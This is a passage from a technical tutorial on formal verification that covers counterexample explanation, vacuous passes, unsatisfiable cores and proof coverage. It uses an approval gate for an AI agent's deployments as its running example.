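The group is also small. If all four engineers who proposed a correct fix the first time did so again, then five improved and none got worse. If the explanation made no difference and each change was equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, all five changes would be in the same direction about one time in sixteen. Any other combination of individual changes that gives the same totals would be weaker evidence. The result is encouraging but needs to be repeated.

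Ten of the 12 engineers who answered thought the method was at least probably usable in real development, but only 4 of the 9 who answered said they would probably or definitely use it in their own projects. Most of those who answered negatively said their current tools and processes did not fit well with formal methods or the explanations. Eleven of the 13 engineers thought a list of possible fixes would help.

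### How often researchers test explanations on users

Methods for explaining counterexamples are rarely tested with users. *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2022) examined 116 papers on the subject. Ninety-seven of them evaluated their method, but only six did so with a user study. Most of the other evaluations reported how the method worked on one or more example systems. In one of the six user studies, 17 developers analysed original and shortened counterexamples and spent more time on the originals.

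Because user studies are so rare, researchers have little evidence for choosing one format over another. Of the 116 papers, 54 present the explanation as a diagram, 35 as a modified trace and only 17 as text. One group of researchers considers a table much more readable than NuSMV's standard output, while another considers tables suitable for mechanical analysis but hard for people to read.

The review suggests matching the format to the reader:

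| Reader | Suggested format |
|---|---|
| Expert in both formal methods and the application | Trace or table, close to the raw output |
| Expert in the application with some knowledge of formal methods | Fault tree, block diagram or program code |
| Expert in the application only | Text in structured English |

These suggestions are plausible, but they rest mainly on the reviewers' judgement. However, a railway project the reviewers describe gives a concrete reason to prefer text. Its researchers considered animating counterexamples, but the animation would have shown two trains on the same stretch of track at moments when this was not an error. They chose written explanations because viewers might have stopped there and blamed the wrong event.

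### Templates

The simplest way to produce text is to fill in a template. Moreira and Campos (2024), in *A Language for Explaining Counterexamples*, demonstrate this with a washing machine. The requirement is that the machine must always either have error code 0 or be in its error state. NuSMV finds a counterexample with three states:

| State | Load | Machine state | Error code |
|---|---|---|---|
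| 31.1 | empty | starting phase | 0 |
| 31.2 | overloaded | error state | 4 |
| 31.3 | loaded | beginning door check | (not printed) |

The requirement fails in the last state. Someone has removed the excess laundry and the machine has left its error state, but the error code is still 4. NuSMV prints only the values that change, so it leaves the error code, the most important value, out of that state. A reader has to remember it from the state before.

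The method of Moreira and Campos compares the formula with a library of patterns. A formula of the form "always A or B" selects a template that reads roughly, "Either A or B should always be the case. However, in state S neither holds, and the values are X and Y." The tool fills in the state and the values from the trace, including the 4 that NuSMV left out. It takes the wording for A and B from a vocabulary that someone wrote for the washing machine, so "error = 0" becomes a phrase about no error occurring.

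If no pattern fits, the tool prints "No matching pattern found for the specified property." This doesn't help the user, but it doesn't mislead her. The drawback is that templates take work to write. A pattern can match any simple condition, but its operators, such as "always" and "eventually", are fixed, so each new arrangement of operators needs a new entry.

Templates can be wrong despite their reputation for accuracy, because they copy facts from the trace but a person writes the wording. One of the paper's sample templates, filled in with its sample vocabulary, would produce the claim that the error code is not 0 at the end of the path, "and despite this the current state is the error state". In the trace, the machine has left the error state by then, which is why the requirement fails. A mistake like this would recur in every explanation that used the entry, although a reviewer would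 only have to correct it once.

### Checking generated text by rebuilding the evidence

A neural network can vary the wording of its explanations without a new template for every case, but it can also invent details. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, test for invented details automatically. They argue that a faithful explanation should be enough on its own to reconstruct the certificate, which is a machine-checkable record of the evidence for a verdict, such as a counterexample or a proof.

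Their system has three parts. One network turns a certificate C into an English explanation. A second network sees only that explanation and produces a reconstructed certificate C′. A conventional program then extracts the set of facts F from each certificate and compares them:

soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|

Soundness is the share of reconstructed facts that are correct, and completeness is the share of original facts that survive. Suppose the certificate for the faulty gate contains four facts: ok is 1 at step 3, and at step 4 req is 1, ok is 0 and run is 1. Two explanations might score as follows:

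| Explanation | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| "At step 4, the code ran without approval." | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| "Approval arrived at step 3. At step 4 it was still in force, the agent asked to deploy, and the code ran." | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The second explanation covers more of the certificate, but its one error makes a violation look like normal behaviour. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore count an explanation as sound only if every reconstructed fact is correct. They are less strict about completeness because a reader can do without some steps of a long path.

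#### The 90% result

The researchers, who work at the bank J.P. Morgan, tested their system on 420 certificates from financial compliance processes with 207 named states, such as "SanctionsScreening". It produced sound explanations for 378 certificates (90.0%). For comparison, they tried all 16 pairings of four language models. One model wrote the explanation, and another model or a separate instance of the same one reconstructed the certificate. The best pair, Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles, reached 76.1%.

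The two figures come from different numbers of attempts. The researchers ran their trained network with 37 settings for generating text. For some types of certificate they used one setting chosen in advance, but for the others they generated an explanation with every setting and kept the one with the highest completeness score. Each language-model pair had only one attempt per certificate. The language models did better than the trained network when it was also limited to one attempt, since its best single setting was sound in only 61.7% of cases.

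Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that 37 attempts are practical only for a small network. They estimate that 37 language-model calls would take about six minutes and cost $0.74 per certificate, compared with a fifth of a second and no fee for their system. The difference matters to a bank that processes 10,000 certificates a day, but an engineer with one puzzling failure could easily wait six minutes.

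The scoring is also strict about spelling. In one example, a language model wrote "CounterPartyExposure" instead of "CounterpartyExposure", and the capital P was enough for the whole explanation to count as unsound. The small network avoids such slips by copying names from the certificate. But a lookup in the list of 207 names would fix that error, which would not mislead any reader. The network's errors were often more serious. In 20 of its 42 failures, it gave a state the wrong role in the argument.

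The network also depends partly on familiar phrasing. The researchers trained it on explanations from 48 templates, four for each type of certificate. When they held back one template of each type for testing, soundness fell to 82.4%.

#### What a successful reconstruction leaves open

The score depends on the second network, which the researchers trained together with the first. Given correct reference explanations, the second network reconstructed 96.4% of the certificates without a wrong fact. The researchers conclude that 90.0% is a lower bound, because this network sometimes fails on a faithful explanation. But it could also produce the right fact from a vague or mistaken sentence, which would raise the score. Choosing among 37 explanations by how well the same network recovers the facts from them increases that risk.

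Two networks trained together might also develop a private code that means nothing to people. To test this, Rodriguez and colleagues altered the explanations before the second network read them. Shuffling the words cut soundness from 61.7% to 6.2%, and replacing the content with random words cut it to zero, so the second network relies on the words and their order. The researchers say they cannot fully exclude subtler forms of adaptation between the two networks.

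The comparison also covers only the facts the program extracts. The published rules list states, paths and numerical bounds but not the verdict, so an explanation could confuse "holds" with "fails" and still get full marks. The sample explanations refer to the requirement only as "the property", so a compliance officer would learn which states the system passed through but not which rule it broke. The Bosch explanations quote the requirement in full.

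A successful reconstruction does not show that a person understands the explanation. The people responsible for the bank's processes told the researchers that the texts were understandable and useful, but the researchers left a formal study with readers to future work.

### Language models and hardware failures

*Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) uses a general-purpose language model to explain failures in chip designs. The model receives the failed property, a short extract from the trace and the most relevant signal changes, then writes a brief account of what triggered the failure and which expectation the circuit violated. The researchers judge this account by whether it identifies the right clock cycle, signals and mechanism without adding claims that the trace doesn't support. These criteria are closer to what an engineer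 needs than a count of matching state names, because an explanation can contain all the right names and still describe the wrong mechanism.

*FVDebug* (2025) presents a system that also proposes repairs. It generates several competing hypotheses about the cause, looks for evidence for each in the trace and the design, and ranks them. The engineer receives a report with the ranked hypotheses, a timeline of causes and suggested code changes. As with the Bosch engineers, finding the cause was easier than finding the repair. On 38 real hardware failures, the system's hypotheses scored 95.6% for quality, while its first suggested fix worked in 71.1% of cases and at least one of five worked in 86.8%.

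*Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers bugs that appear when engineers simulate a chip design or convert it into a circuit, rather than counterexamples from a model checker. For each of the 34 cases, OpenAI's o3-mini found the correct cause in at least one of five attempts.

Success within five attempts is more useful for repairs than for explanations. An engineer has to work out for herself which of five explanations is right, but she can run the model checker on five proposed repairs and discard those that still fail. However, the checker would still accept a repair that made the approval gate block every deployment.

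## Checking that a pass is not vacuous

Ilan Beer and three colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design at the company. They added, in a passage that Chockler quotes, that such passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. A failure comes with a trace to study, but most tools of the time returned nothing with a pass, so an engineer had little reason to doubt it.

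Tool makers responded by adding an automatic second check, which is now standard in industrial model checkers. The tool makes the property stricter and tests it again. If the stricter property also passes, part of the original did not affect the verdict.

### How the second check works

Beer and colleagues called a pass vacuous if the property contains a subformula that the engineer could replace with any other formula without changing the verdict. A subformula is any part of a formula that is itself a formula, such as run, ok or run → ok in the gate's property G(run → ok).

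No tool can try every possible replacement, so the IBM researchers accepted only certain kinds of formula and tested one replacement in each. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (1999), Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the check to every subformula and to a much wider range of formulas. One replacement per subformula is still enough, because there is always one that makes the formula at least as hard to satisfy as any other would.

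Which one depends on the subformula's polarity. A subformula under an even number of negations has positive polarity, and one under an odd number has negative polarity. Since run → ok is short for "(not run) or ok", run is negative and ok is positive. The procedure is then:

1. Replace a positive subformula with false, or a negative one with true.
2. Run the model checker on the new property.
3. If it passes, report a vacuous pass. Any other replacement would pass as well.
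4. If it fails, keep the counterexample as a witness.

For the gate, replacing ok with false gives G(run → false), which means code never runs. Replacing run with true gives G(true → ok), which means approval is always in force.

The witness in step 4 is a useful by-product. It is a counterexample to "code never runs", which means it is a run of the system in which code does run. The original property has already passed, so it holds in that run too, and the engineer gets an example of the gate letting approved code through.

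### The gate with and without requests

Suppose the engineer forgets to model the agent, so req stays at 0. Then run is always 0, and even the faulty gate passes G(run → ok). The second check catches the mistake because G(run → false) also passes. The other stricter property, G ok, fails because the person may withhold approval, but the check raises an alarm if either stricter property passes.

When she lets req vary, the faulty gate fails with the trace from before. She repairs it, and G(run → ok) passes again. This time G(run → false) fails after a single step, and the witness is that step, where req, ok and run are all 1. G ok also fails, perhaps on a step where all three signals are 0. G(run → ok) holds on that step only because run is 0, which confirms that the condition matters. But the step reveals little about the gate, since nobody asked to deploy. To see the gate block a request,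 she has to ask the tool for a step where req is 1 and ok is 0.

She can't locate the mistake from the alarm alone. A gate that blocks every deployment also passes G(run → false), even with a realistic agent in the model. She can distinguish the two cases by searching for a trace in which req and ok are both 1. If one exists and the code still doesn't run, the gate is at fault.

The check also misses some bad assumptions, such as the earlier one that nobody ever withdraws an approval. The faulty gate passes under it, and no vacuity alarm follows. Code runs in some of the remaining runs and approval is absent in others, so both stricter properties fail as they should. The trouble is that G(run → ok) doesn't mention withdrawal. She could add a property that does:

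G((ok and X not ok) → X not run)

Here X p means that p is true at the next step, so the formula requires that nothing runs at the moment an approval disappears. Under the bad assumption, no approval ever disappears. The property therefore still passes when the tool replaces "X not run" with false, and the tool raises an alarm. A vacuity check only tests the parts of a specification that somebody wrote, so an engineer who worries about a particular situation should put it in the condition of a property.

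### What a thorough check finds

In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi (2002) measured how much a thorough check adds to IBM's single replacement. They replaced every leaf of a formula, where a leaf is one appearance of a signal. Larger subformulas need no separate test, because replacing a larger part gives a property at least as strict as replacing a leaf inside it.

A formula with twenty leaves needs twenty extra checks, which would be slow to run one after another. Purandare and Somenzi's algorithm runs them together. It works from the innermost parts of the formula outwards and computes the set of states in which each part is true. The set for a stricter version always lies inside the set for the original, or contains it if the part is negated, so the tool can use one result as a starting point for the next. It also detects when two replacements lead to the same computation.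 The work still grows with the square of the formula's length in the worst case, but in practice the total time was usually close to that of model checking alone, and occasionally shorter.

| | Formulas | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 588 | 88 |
| Vacuous according to IBM's method | 34 (6%) | 8 (9%) |
| Vacuous according to the thorough check | 100 (17%) | 35 (40%) |

The 17% is weak support for IBM's 20%, because IBM's method found only 6% on Purandare and Somenzi's models, partly because it could handle only 411 of the 588 formulas. The two collections were also very different. IBM counted first runs on new chips, while Purandare and Somenzi's models included puzzles such as tic-tac-toe as well as processor components.

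The tool raised more alarms than one would expect from the number of formulas. It generated 2,880 stricter properties, and 547 of them passed, each counting as an alarm. Three models accounted for 250 of the alarms, and one model with only 11 properties produced 128, which would give an engineer about a dozen alarms to read for each property.

Some of the alarms were useful. For example, one property of a floating-point multiplier circuit required that valid inputs always lead to a valid output. IBM's method found nothing wrong, because valid inputs did occur. The thorough check tried 24 replacements, and 20 of them passed. Examining these, Purandare and Somenzi found that the environment model never set one of the circuit's inputs and that an overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent. They also found that the output was valid whatever the inputs, so the engineer could drop the property's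 condition and prove a stronger property.

Another alarm, raised on a model of the dining philosophers puzzle, did not point to a real problem. In the puzzle, neighbours at a round table share chopsticks, and no two of them may hold the same one. The property listed the states a philosopher can be in, such as "holding the left chopstick" or "holding both". The model stored each state as two bits, one per chopstick, so a shorter formula about the bits meant the same thing. The tool reported vacuous passes, although rewriting the property would not have improved the verification. *Semantic Vacuity* (2015) proposes a definition of vacuity that doesn't depend on how an engineer writes the formula, and reports that tools can apply it efficiently to real examples.

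Purandare and Somenzi considered the noise acceptable, and most of the vacuous passes they found led to better verification. But they were studying the alarms as researchers, and a designer with a deadline may disagree.

### Which vacuous passes matter

A traffic light shows why designers object. A natural property is G(car → F green), which means that whenever a car approaches, the light eventually turns green. Many lights turn green at regular intervals whether or not a car is waiting. Such a light also satisfies GF green (it always turns green again), so the condition "car" is irrelevant and the tool reports a vacuous pass. But nothing is wrong with the light, and the property isn't really wrong either, because engineers often apply one standard set of properties to many designs, including lights that do respond to cars.

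Ben-David and Kupferman (2013), in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, warn that users who see many vacuity alarms may disregard all of them, including the real ones. Some tools already report only particular kinds of vacuity because designers complained. In 1997, Shoham Ben-David and three other IBM researchers had written that vacuous passes always indicate a problem. Both statements can be true because the 1997 method tested only one carefully chosen subformula per property, while later methods tested many more.

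#### Replacing every occurrence at once

Roy Armoni and colleagues proposed a stronger definition of vacuity in 2003 to catch cases that the leaf-by-leaf check misses. Suppose the engineer mistypes the gate's property as G(ok → ok), which every system satisfies. Replacing the first ok with true gives G ok, and replacing the second with false gives G(not ok). Both fail if ok is sometimes true and sometimes false, so the leaf-by-leaf check does not report the pass as vacuous.

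Armoni and colleagues replace all occurrences of a subformula at once with a new signal x, which may take any value at any step. If the property still holds for every x, the subformula is irrelevant. G(x → x) always holds, so this definition exposes the typing error.

Their definition also removes an oddity that Gurfinkel and Chechik describe in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010). Under the older definition, which replaces p with formulas about the model's own signals, adding an unrelated signal can change whether a pass is vacuous. One example is the property that p, once true, is still true at the next step. If none of the model's signals ever changes, the property passes under every replacement, so the pass is vacuous. If the model also includes an unrelated clock that flips at every step, replacing p with the clock makes the property fail, so the pass is no longer vacuous.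 Replacing p with a free signal x gives the same answer with or without the clock.

For properties about individual runs, which include all the gate's properties, the stronger check belongs to the same complexity class as model checking itself. Checking is harder for branching-time logics, in which a formula can also require that a certain kind of run exists. Gurfinkel and Chechik show that the definition of vacuity has to change again for these logics, and that detecting it takes exponential time in the worst case for CTL, a common branching-time logic, and doubly exponential time for its extension CTL*. When a subformula occurs only once, or the formula makes claims only about all runs, detecting a vacuous pass is no harder than model checking.

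None of this reduces false alarms. The word "car" occurs once in the traffic-light property, so the old and new definitions agree, and the tool still reports it.

A tool can find mistakes like G(ok → ok) without a model of the system. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues (2008), in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, prove that a specification passes vacuously in every system that satisfies it exactly when it is equivalent to one of its own stricter versions. Their example requires a grant to follow eventually if the system is busy, and also if it isn't, which is equivalent to requiring that grants keep coming. Detecting this takes about as much computation as checking that the specification doesn't contradict itself. Fisman and colleagues also conclude from experience that no single definition of vacuity is best.

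#### Redundancy as a reason for an alarm

Chockler gives a simpler example of a questionable alarm. The property is G(p or q), and both p and q are always true in the system. Replacing either one with false leaves the property true because the other still holds, so the tool reports vacuity in both. But specifications often leave designers some freedom, so it isn't suspicious for a design to satisfy a specification in two ways at once.

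The definition of vacuity is wrong here for the same reason that the simple definition of a cause was wrong on the gate's six-step trace, where either violation was enough to make the property fail. Contingencies solve this problem too. If p is false, the verdict depends on q, so q matters, and p matters by the same argument. If each replacement counts as one change, p and q each have responsibility 1/2.

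The same test keeps the alarm for a gate that never receives requests. ok could matter only if run were set to 1 throughout, but that breaks the property as soon as approval is absent, and a contingency may not change the verdict by itself. So ok does not matter, and the alarm is justified. Unfortunately, the test also keeps the traffic-light alarm. Turning off the green light breaks the property as soon as a car arrives, so no contingency of this kind makes "car" matter.

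Chockler notes that computing responsibility in full is intractable for all but very small systems, although a tool can limit the search to the most influential causes. An engineer can usually recognize the redundancy in G(p or q) herself in less time than this method takes.

#### Reporting only conditions that never arise

The opposite approach is to look for a narrower kind of vacuity. In 1994 Derek Beatty and Randal Bryant described "antecedent failure", in which the "if" part of a property never comes true. In *Vacuity in practice* (2015), Ben-David, Copty and colleagues extend this idea to conditions that unfold over several steps and call it temporal antecedent failure. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property.

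The withdrawal property for the gate has such a condition, which is approval at one step and no approval at the next. To check the property, a tool builds an automaton, a small state machine that tracks how much of the condition has occurred in a run. If nobody ever withdraws an approval, the automaton never gets past the first half of the condition. Ben-David and colleagues use the automaton already built for the original property to detect vacuity and explain it, which hardly increases the total run time.

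This makes the check light enough on computation to run on every property, and it raises no warning about the traffic light, since cars do arrive. But it covers fewer cases, and would have missed the multiplier's faulty exponent because valid inputs did occur there.

Another way to reduce alarms is to report a pass as vacuous only if the environment alone guarantees it. Marsha Chechik and colleagues proposed this in 2007, after observing that people doing verification often saw no problem in the alarms. This check would detect the missing requests in the gate's model. But Ben-David and Kupferman object that some real vacuities don't come from the environment, and a gate that blocks every deployment causes one of these.

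#### Ranking the alarms

Ben-David and Kupferman prefer to keep all the alarms and put the most suspicious first. They calculate the probability that the stricter property holds in a random run, where a fair coin flip determines the value of each signal at each step. The less likely a property is to hold by chance, the more surprising it is that the system satisfies it.

G(not req) has probability 0, because a coin tossed forever will come up heads at some point. GF ready has probability 1 for the same reason. So if G(req → F ready) passes vacuously, the alarm "there are never any requests" goes to the top of the list, and "ready keeps coming back" goes to the bottom. The same ranking puts the traffic-light alarm last.

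Most specifications in practice have the form "G something", and Ben-David and Kupferman prove that these always have probability 0 or 1, which makes for a coarse ranking. They refine it by removing the outer G and measuring how far the probability drops when the stricter formula replaces the original. For two of the gate's properties this gives:

| Property | Stricter version | Meaning | Probability | Drop without the outer G |
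|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(run → ok) | G(not run) | Code never runs | 0 | 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 |
| G(run → ok) | G ok | Approval is always in force | 0 | 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 |
| G((req and ok) → F run) | G not(req and ok) | No request ever has approval | 0 | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 |
| G((req and ok) → F run) | GF run | Code keeps running again and again | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The first three alarms would each indicate a serious mistake in the model, so they deserve their high rank. The last is harder to dismiss than the one in the traffic light example. The repaired gate satisfies GF run only if the environment assumptions guarantee that approved requests keep coming. Those assumptions rule out a reviewer who refuses everything, and the company would surely want to know that. Ben-David and Kupferman acknowledge that a low-ranked alarm can reveal a condition the designer didn't know about. They argue only that someone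 with time for a single alarm should choose one from the top of the ranking.

Calculating the exact probability is as hard as model checking in the worst case (both problems are PSPACE-complete), so they propose an estimate that takes time proportional to the length of the formula. A signal counts as 1/2, "not" turns e into 1 − e, and "and" multiplies the two estimates. F p counts as 1 unless the estimate for p is 0, and G p counts as 0 unless the estimate for p is 1. The rule for p U q uses the fact that it holds if q is true now, or if q is false, p is true and p U q holds from the next step on. Writing e(p) and e(q) for the estimates of the parts, this gives

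e(p U q) = e(q) + (1 − e(q)) · e(p) · e(p U q)

and therefore

e(p U q) = e(q) / (1 − (1 − e(q)) · e(p))

which is 2/3 when p and q are single signals.

The estimate treats the parts of a formula as independent, so it gives "p and not p" a value of 1/4, although the true probability is 0. Ben-David and Kupferman welcome many of these errors, because they occur in oddly constructed formulas. For example, G(p or not p) has probability 1 but an estimate of 0, so an alarm about it goes to the top of the list, where someone will notice that the formula is trivial. Errors can also push a real problem down the list, but Ben-David and Kupferman consider this rare.

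The paper supports the ranking with worked examples and its authors' experience rather than a trial with designers. Ranking the alarms adds little work to a thorough check, but nobody should use the ranking to delete alarms without reading them.

### Vacuous passes in testing

The same idea applies when an engineer has only a set of tests. Suppose she runs the real gate through 50 test sessions in which the tester approves every request immediately and never withdraws approval. No session violates G(run → ok). But if approval is in force from the start of each session, the stricter property G ok also holds in all 50, which shows that the tests never checked whether the gate blocks a run without approval.

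*Vacuity in Testing* (Ball and Kupferman, 2008) distinguishes strong vacuity from weak vacuity. Under strong vacuity, the system satisfies the stricter property in every possible run, so some behaviour the specification's writer expected cannot happen. Under weak vacuity, the stricter property holds in all the tests, so either the expected behaviour cannot happen or the tests are incomplete. The 50 sessions are an example of weak vacuity, and one session with an unapproved request would show which explanation is correct. An AI evaluation can similarly pass without testing anything.

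Ball and Kupferman also apply the definition to run-time monitors. Such a monitor moves from state to state as it follows a test, and gets stuck when the system violates the property. The tests pass vacuously if they would all still pass after an engineer deleted one of the monitor's transitions. A monitor for the gate needs one transition for steps where nothing runs and another for steps where code runs with approval. If no code runs in any test, the second transition is never used, so the tests pass vacuously.

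Measuring how much of the program the tests execute doesn't replace this check. Specifications and programs often have different structures, so tests can execute every line of a program and leave part of its specification unused. Replacing one occurrence at a time takes little computation here, since the tool only has to re-evaluate the property on recorded runs.

### A procedure for engineers

An engineer who has just received a pass can go from the cheap checks to the expensive ones:

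1. **Check the specification alone.** Run an inherent-vacuity check if the tool has one. Otherwise, look for conditions that repeat their conclusions, as in G(ok → ok), and for cases that cancel out.
2. **Make every condition happen.** For each property of the form "if A, then B", ask the tool for a run in which A occurs. Hardware engineers call this a cover. Verification Academy's *Minimizing Constraints to Debug Vacuous Proofs* reports that most design bugs missed by model checking in industry come down to a cover that fails.
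3. **If a cover fails, find the assumptions responsible.** Remove one assumption and try again. If the cover still fails, leave that assumption out. If it succeeds, put the assumption back. After one pass through the list, the remaining assumptions are a smallest set, in the sense that removing any one of them would let A happen. If none remain, the fault is in the design or in A itself.
4. **Read the witness.** Check that it shows the situation the property was meant for. For the gate, one witness should show approved code running and another should show the gate refusing a request. If the tool returns a trivial run, add the missing detail to the cover.
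5. **Run the leaf-by-leaf check on the most important properties.** Start with the alarms whose stricter versions are least likely to hold by chance. For each alarm, correct the model, adopt the stricter property, or write down why the redundancy is harmless.
6. **Repeat steps 2 to 4 whenever an assumption changes.** A new assumption can make a sound pass vacuous without changing the verdict.

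## Finding out what a pass depended on

A vacuity check shows whether each part of a property mattered to the verdict. It doesn't show which parts of the design or which assumptions the proof relied on. The repaired gate might pass because it checks approvals correctly, or because a stray rule about the environment stops the agent from ever asking. The engineer sees "holds" in both cases. Many solvers can also list the facts they used, which often lets her tell the two cases apart.

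### How a solver names the facts it used

A verification tool that relies on an SMT solver uses proof by contradiction. The tool gives the solver the description of the system, the assumptions, and the negation of the goal. Any values that satisfy all three are a counterexample. If there are none, the goal follows from the description and the assumptions.

For one step of the repaired gate, the constraints might be:

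| Label | Constraint | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | run → req | The gate |
| c2 | run → ok | The gate |
| c3 | not req | An environment rule that someone added by accident |
| g1 | run | Opposite of the goal: code runs |
| g2 | not ok | Opposite of the goal: approval is absent |

These constraints contradict each other, so the gate passes. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the constraints that is already contradictory. To get one, the tool labels each constraint and asks for the core after the check:

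```
(assert (! (=> run req) :named c1))
(assert (! (=> run ok)  :named c2))
(assert (! (not req)    :named c3))
(assert (! run          :named g1))
(assert (! (not ok)     :named g2))
(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
```

The solver might return c2, g1 and g2. If code runs, c2 requires approval, and g2 rules approval out. This proof needed neither c1 nor c3.

The solver could also return all five labels, because the full set is contradictory too. A core is minimal if removing any one of its constraints makes the rest satisfiable, and solvers generally don't guarantee minimal cores. A tool can make a core minimal by removing its constraints one at a time and putting back only those whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, much like the search for the assumptions behind a failed cover.

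A problem can have several minimal cores, and the order of deletion determines which one the tool finds. If it works down the table from c1, it ends with {c2, run, not ok}. If it tries deleting c2 first and then the others in order, it ends with {c1, c3, run}, meaning that code runs only on request and there are never any requests.

The core {c1, c3, run} doesn't contain "not ok", so the contradiction arises whether or not approval is in force, and the pass is vacuous. The replacement test would also show this. If the solver returns {c2, run, not ok} instead, the engineer can't tell from the core that the pass is vacuous, even though that core is minimal and looks like the proof they wanted.

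She can find out by deleting "not ok" before any other constraint. If the remaining four still contradict each other, the pass is vacuous. This check takes one extra solver call per goal. The labels also have to be fine enough to separate "run" from "not ok". If the tool had put them under a single label, that label would appear in both cores, and neither core would reveal the problem.

### Cores for design models

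According to Jackson's *increasing modelling confidence with unsat core* (2008), solver developers first produced unsatisfiable cores to certify that their solvers' answers were correct. Researchers at MIT then used them in Alloy, a language for describing software designs. Alloy's analyzer looks for counterexamples up to a limit on the number of objects, called the scope. In *Debugging Overconstrained Declarative Models Using Unsatisfiable Cores*, Shlyakhter, Seater and colleagues used cores to find models whose rules are so strict that they exclude behaviour the designer wanted to allow.

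Jackson says those early cores were too big to be useful. Alloy translates each line of a model into many small logical clauses, and a small core of clauses can involve many lines. Torlak, Chang and Jackson therefore applied deletion to the model's own constraints in *Finding Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of Declarative Specifications*. On 21 test problems, the older method's cores were on average 2.4 times as large as the minimal ones.

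Deletion is slow because every test needs another solver run. To save time, Torlak and colleagues' algorithm keeps the intermediate solver conclusions that don't depend on the deleted constraint. On two problems with 41 constraints each, plain deletion had not finished after an hour, while their algorithm took about three minutes on one and a minute and a half on the other.

They illustrate the method with a mistake that one of them had made. The model defined an instance, which makes all the logical clauses in a set true, and a refutation, which proves that the clauses can't all be true. The researchers checked that no set of clauses has both. Alloy found no counterexample, but the minimal core left out the entire definition of an instance, so the check would have passed however an instance was defined. The definition of a refutation turned out to be so strict that no refutation could exist.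 After the researchers corrected it, the core included both definitions.

A core can also show that the scope is too small. In another check, the core kept growing as the researchers raised the scope from 2, and Alloy found a counterexample at scope 5. A core that stops growing is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that there are no counterexamples at larger scopes.

### Cores for proofs about runs of any length

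Model checkers that prove a property for runs of every length usually use induction. They show that the property is true at the start and that each step preserves it, often using lemmas, which are extra facts the tool discovers along the way. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016) extended unsatisfiable cores to these proofs in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*.

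Suppose property P holds for the system (I, T), where I describes the starting states and T is the set of rules T₁, …, Tₙ that govern each step. A subset S of T is an inductive validity core if P also holds for (I, S). The core is minimal if no smaller part of S is enough. Dropping a rule frees the value that the rule defined, so the reduced system can do everything the original could and more.

Their first example is a filter that combines an input with its previous output, takes the absolute value of the result and adds that to a running total. The property is that the total is never negative. This holds however the filter combines the two numbers, so the minimal core omits the combining rule. A conventional dependency analysis would keep the rule because the total depends on it. The engineer can see from the core that her proof is no evidence that the rule is correct.

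Deletion takes even more computation here than in Alloy, because after each deletion the tool has to find a new inductive proof, perhaps with new lemmas. Ghassabani and colleagues prove that deciding whether a core is minimal is as hard as model checking. Their faster method starts from the finished proof, discards the lemmas the proof didn't need, and uses the solver to find which rules the remaining argument used.

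The tests covered 476 models with properties that hold. With the solver Z3, the fast method added an average of 17% to proof time, while continuing until the core was guaranteed to be minimal added about 3,200%. The fast method's cores were on average 21% larger than minimal, which is good enough for most purposes, but the worst was more than eight times the minimal size.

### Measuring how much of a design the properties cover

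An engineer who has proved several properties may ask whether they cover the whole design. The traditional way to find out is mutation, which means changing one part of the design and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the properties don't cover that part. *Proof-based coverage metrics for formal verification* (2017) points out that mutation takes a lot of computation because every change creates another verification problem, and proposes using cores instead.

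When there are several minimal cores, the coverage score depends on how the engineer counts. Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek, in *Efficient Generation of All Minimal Inductive Validity Cores*, give the example of a switch that turns on a device when an aircraft descends below a certain altitude. It has two altimeters, and a low reading from either one turns on the device. The property requires only that the device be on when both readings are low. There are two minimal cores, one for each altimeter, because either reading is enough for the proof. With the three measures that Ghassabani (2018), in *Inductive Validity Cores*, defines, the eight elements of the model score as follows:

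| An element counts as covered if it is in | Covered elements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| one chosen minimal core | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| at least one minimal core | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| every minimal core | 3 of 8 | 38% |

Ghassabani proves that one established form of mutation coverage, which replaces an element with a free input, always gives the strictest of these scores. It would count neither altimeter as covered, because the property can still be proved when either one is removed alone. But when both are removed, the model with the three remaining elements no longer satisfies the property. A single minimal core is always enough to rebuild the proof, so it better shows what the pass depended on.

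The strict measure is still useful because it shows that the property would not detect a fault in one altimeter. If the engineer strengthened the property to "the device is on when either reading is low", the proof would need both altimeters.

When no element is in every core, Ghassabani and colleagues take this as a sign that the design satisfies the requirement in several ways, as a fault-tolerant system should. The gate is a counterexample, because its cores, leaving aside the negated goal, are {c2} and {c1, c3}, which share no elements, yet the apparent backup is only the accidental rule that nobody ever makes a request. Likewise, when any tool lists the rules behind a verdict, as some AI guardrails do, the list may be only one of several sufficient sets.

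Most models in the tests had no such ambiguity, with 394 of 475 having a single minimal core. Finding all the cores added an average of 31 times the original proof time, compared with 19 times for finding one guaranteed minimal core. In 12 models, the full search found a smaller core than the search for one did, and the largest reduction was from 30 elements to 5.

Chip designers can get similar information from commercial tools. According to *LASA* (2025), Cadence's JasperGold reports both the logic that can influence an assertion and the "proof core", the smaller part required for the assertion to hold. Coverage can be low because properties are missing, but *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification* (2026) notes that it also stays incomplete when the environment assumptions are so strict that a property's condition never occurs.

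### Coverage for programs in Dafny

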